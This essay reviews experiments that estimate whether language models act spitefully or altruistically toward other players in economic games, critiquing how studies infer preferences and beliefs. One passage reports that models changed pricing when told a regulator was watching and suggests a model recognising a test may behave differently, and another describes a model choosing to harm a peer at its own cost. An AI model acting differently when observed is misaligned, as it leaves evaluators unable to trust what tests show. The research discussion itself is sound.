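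The games could reveal spite. In one possible scenario of the collective-risk game, the two players must together contribute 10 tokens to avoid a 90% risk of losing everything they kept that round, and the partner always contributes 2. If the model contributes 8, it keeps 2 and the partner keeps 8. If it contributes nothing, it keeps 1 on average and the partner keeps 0.8. Refusing to contribute thus costs the model 1 token and the partner 7.2, which is worthwhile only if w is below about −0.14. Abels and colleagues note that their framework does not depend on this particular utility function, so they could fit the same records again with negative values of s. Testing a persona instructed to make its partner lose would then show whether the method can detect spite.

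### What the model expects of its opponent

In most real records, the observer doesn't know what a player expected its partner to do, so a wrong belief can look like a motive. Disclosing the partner's rule removes this problem. If a model knows that a low contribution will bring one round of punishment, the observer knows what the model should expect and can calculate how much each choice is worth. Without disclosure, suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates in 10% of rounds, but a self-interested player with β = 1 believes it cooperates in 90%. The player's log-odds of defecting are then 1.9. An observer who assumes that the player knows the true rate expects log-odds of 1.1 − 3.9w, and wrongly infers a w of about −0.2.

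Some researchers estimate the beliefs instead. *Escaping the Nash Trap* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), cited by Abels and colleagues, used models' choices in simple games to infer what the models assumed about their opponents' reasoning.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to them. The researchers compared several explanations of each player's choices. A player might repeat what had paid well, predict the employer's next move from its past moves, or also anticipate how the employer would react to the player's own moves. The last explanation fitted people's choices best.

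For three of the models, Sohail and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a prediction of the employer's next move and used it to select the best reply:

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

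Gemini earned much more with the second prompt even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so a high payoff is poor evidence that a model understands its opponent. Across the groups, players who changed their action more often tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from being harder to predict.

Without the special prompt, GPT-5 did about as well as people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication, it adjusted its depth of reasoning to suit the opponent and did better than people.

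Other models may be less reliable when they need several steps to form a belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes repeated games in which the opponent is one of two types. In the easiest version, a model only has to match the opponent's moves to a fixed strategy. In the hardest, it has to work out an equilibrium from each of two payoff tables, estimate the opponent's strategy and decide which equilibrium that strategy is closer to. Models could form accurate beliefs when the steps were separate, but could fail when they had to combine them. Wrong beliefs are therefore most likely in complicated games, where an observer would also find them hardest to spot.

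Replacing a human opponent with a computer helps to identify spite in people, but this test is also less informative for language models. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) found that models predict different behaviour from human and artificial opponents. If a model treats a computer more kindly than a person, the reason may be this difference in predictions rather than a difference in goodwill.

Sohail and colleagues assumed that the players wanted points, which let them estimate the players' beliefs. Abels and colleagues could estimate preferences because the prompt supplied the beliefs. An observer of two unfamiliar agents in a real market would have to estimate both beliefs and preferences.

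### Envy or a contest

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested more directly whether models prefer others to do worse. They asked eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, to choose between four ways of awarding points to themselves and another model. After the first choice, they told each model whether it was ahead or behind, and by how much. They then told it what the other model had supposedly chosen. The model could change its answer after each step.

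The study does not estimate w, but its three menus would allow it. The table gives the points for the model and then for its peer, followed by the values of w for which that option is the best on the menu:

| Option | First menu | Second menu | Third menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (above −0.2) | 5, 7 (above −0.17) | 5, 9 (above −0.13) |
| B | 4, 2 (−1 to −0.2) | 4, 1 (−0.67 to −0.17) | 4, 1 (−1 to −0.13) |
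| C | 1, −1 (exactly −1) | 2, −2 (−0.75 to −0.67) | 1, −2 (−2 to −1) |
| D | −3, −5 (below −1) | −1, −6 (below −0.75) | −3, −4 (below −2) |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues instead calculated three scores. The first measures sacrifice, although it is meant to show how much a model puts itself first. Its formula gives 0 to a model that takes the most points for itself and 1 to a model that takes the fewest. The second measures the model's lead over its peer, and the third measures how much it reduces the peer's points. None of them identifies spite, because that requires comparing what the model gave up with the harm it did.

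This affects how the study classifies the models. Mistral Small reliably chose option B on the first menu, and the study describes it as cooperative and fair, although option A gives both models more points. Choosing B lowers a model's own score by 1 point and the other model's by 5, so a utility based only on points would need a w below −0.2 to favour it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also chose B throughout the first menu and kept choosing it on the second.

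In the most striking case, a single conversation, Qwen-3-30B switched from A to C after the other model made an aggressive move, giving up 4 points to lower the other's score by 8. The paper calls this spite. However, B would have lowered the other's score by 5 while giving up only 1 point. Choosing C over B gives up 3 more points to lower the other's score by 3 more. Among the available options, C is a best choice only if w is exactly −1. A model with that weight maximises only its lead over the other, and B and D are then as good as C.

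The prompts gave the models a good reason to care about their lead. They presented the task as a 100-point evaluation, included a question about the effect on the other model, and later showed who was ahead. Claude wrote that it chose B because a modest advantage was reasonable in a competitive evaluation. If a model concludes that the higher score wins, its real payoff is its lead, so it will choose as if w were −1 even if it is purely self-interested. Qwen's choice could also have been retaliation or a mistake.

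The second menu is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A model that maximises only its lead should choose D, which puts it 5 points ahead, but Claude and DeepSeek chose B. They seem to have given weight to their own points as well. They may also have been avoiding falling behind, because on every menu only option A leaves the model with fewer points than its peer.

More menus of this kind would not distinguish spite from a belief that the scores decide a contest, because both can produce the same utility function over pairs of points. The researchers would have to change the prompt. They could tell the model that nobody will compare the scores, leave out the messages about who is ahead, and see whether it still gives up points to harm its peer. They could also offer only options that leave the model ahead.

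The study's questionnaire results are inconclusive. When Ramamoorthy and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about a more intelligent rival, it called the rival's success "infuriating" and proposed looking for weaknesses to exploit. On another questionnaire, its answers were the most modest of the eight models'. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may report emotions they do not have.

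### Whether there is a stable utility to find

A sceptic could argue that these models have no utility to estimate, only responses to particular prompts. Results from the prisoner's dilemma are good evidence for this view. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three larger open models cooperated in every round when they had to answer directly. This pattern depended on how the game was presented, not on its payoffs. When one of them, Llama-70B, could reason step by step first, it moved close to the equilibrium, which is to defect. In the earlier example, mutual cooperation implied a w of at least ⅔ and mutual defection a w of at most ¼, so no single weight fits the same model under both conditions.

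*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found limits in how well models adapt to new incentives. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues changed the payoffs and action names in familiar games to test whether models were reasoning or relying on memorised patterns. Estimates of w rely on choices changing when payoffs do, so a memorised answer to a famous game is little evidence of what a model would do elsewhere.

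A model's instructions can reverse the sign of the estimate. In Garra's pricing experiment, the same model seemed friendly to its rival under one set of instructions and mildly spiteful under another.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Under Garra's first set of instructions, warning the models that a regulator was watching lowered prices, which suggests that models can adjust to being observed. A model that works out for itself that it is being observed could do the same, and the estimate would then describe only its behaviour under observation. Neither Abels and colleagues nor Ramamoorthy and colleagues checked for this. An evaluator could hide the same payoffs in an ordinary task, such as dividing a budget between two departments, and compare the model's choices with those it makes in an obvious experiment.

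Some differences between models do persist across settings. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 copies of a model choose where to live in a simulated city of nine districts. Residents were happiest in a half-full district, but preferred one slightly too full to one slightly too empty. Models such as o3-mini mostly moved for their own benefit, but became more altruistic when they could read and post messages on a shared board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often accepted a worse district to improve the city as a whole.

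This altruism may be very weak, though. Suppose a resident moves from a district with 30 people to one with 20, where each district has room for 50. The resident's own satisfaction falls by 0.06, but the other residents gain 1.38 in total. A weight of w = 0.05 on everyone else's satisfaction would justify the move. The prompt also included an instruction to consider both one's own satisfaction and that of the whole city, so the experiment partly measured how the models interpreted this instruction.

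The transfer between games in Abels and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of stability, because the predictions were still reasonably accurate after the incentives changed. But the main transfer tests used models with the same persona in both games, so they show that a model can apply an instruction fairly consistently, not that it has a preference of its own. Without a persona, the models gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in any of the three games, which suggests a consistent default. However, the same models seemed to value both players equally in the battery, which is evidence against such a default.

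The models may have been consistent across the three games partly because the games were worded alike, since presentation strongly affects choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Each game had only one description, which presented the choice as a contribution to a community or as work on a community resource. The battery looked quite different. Researchers could test the effect of wording by describing the same game in several ways and comparing the estimates.

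On present evidence, it makes more sense to assign a utility to a model together with its instructions and setting than to the model alone. Such a utility can still be useful, because a company usually deploys a model with fixed instructions for one kind of task. But a clear result for one prompt is weak evidence about another. Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) argue similarly in *GENSTRAT* that testing strategic skill on a few standard games does not support confident predictions about real markets, so they generate new games automatically. However, these games are zero-sum and so could not reveal spite between two players.

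Training can produce more lasting preferences than a prompt can. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started with GPT-4o, which cooperated too readily and responded little to incentives. They trained one version on choices that maximise its own payoff, and another on choices that also take account of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both were trained on simple economic games, but they also behaved differently when setting prices against a competitor. With instructions that emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged considerably less.

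An observer who estimated only a weight on the competitor's profit would conclude that the moral version was spiteful, because it gave up profit and left the competitor worse off. The observer would miss that its low prices also benefited customers. Researchers could use the same training method to run the missing test of these estimators. They could train one model to have w = −0.5 and another to be self-interested but face a hidden cost, then ask an analyst who sees only their play to tell them apart.
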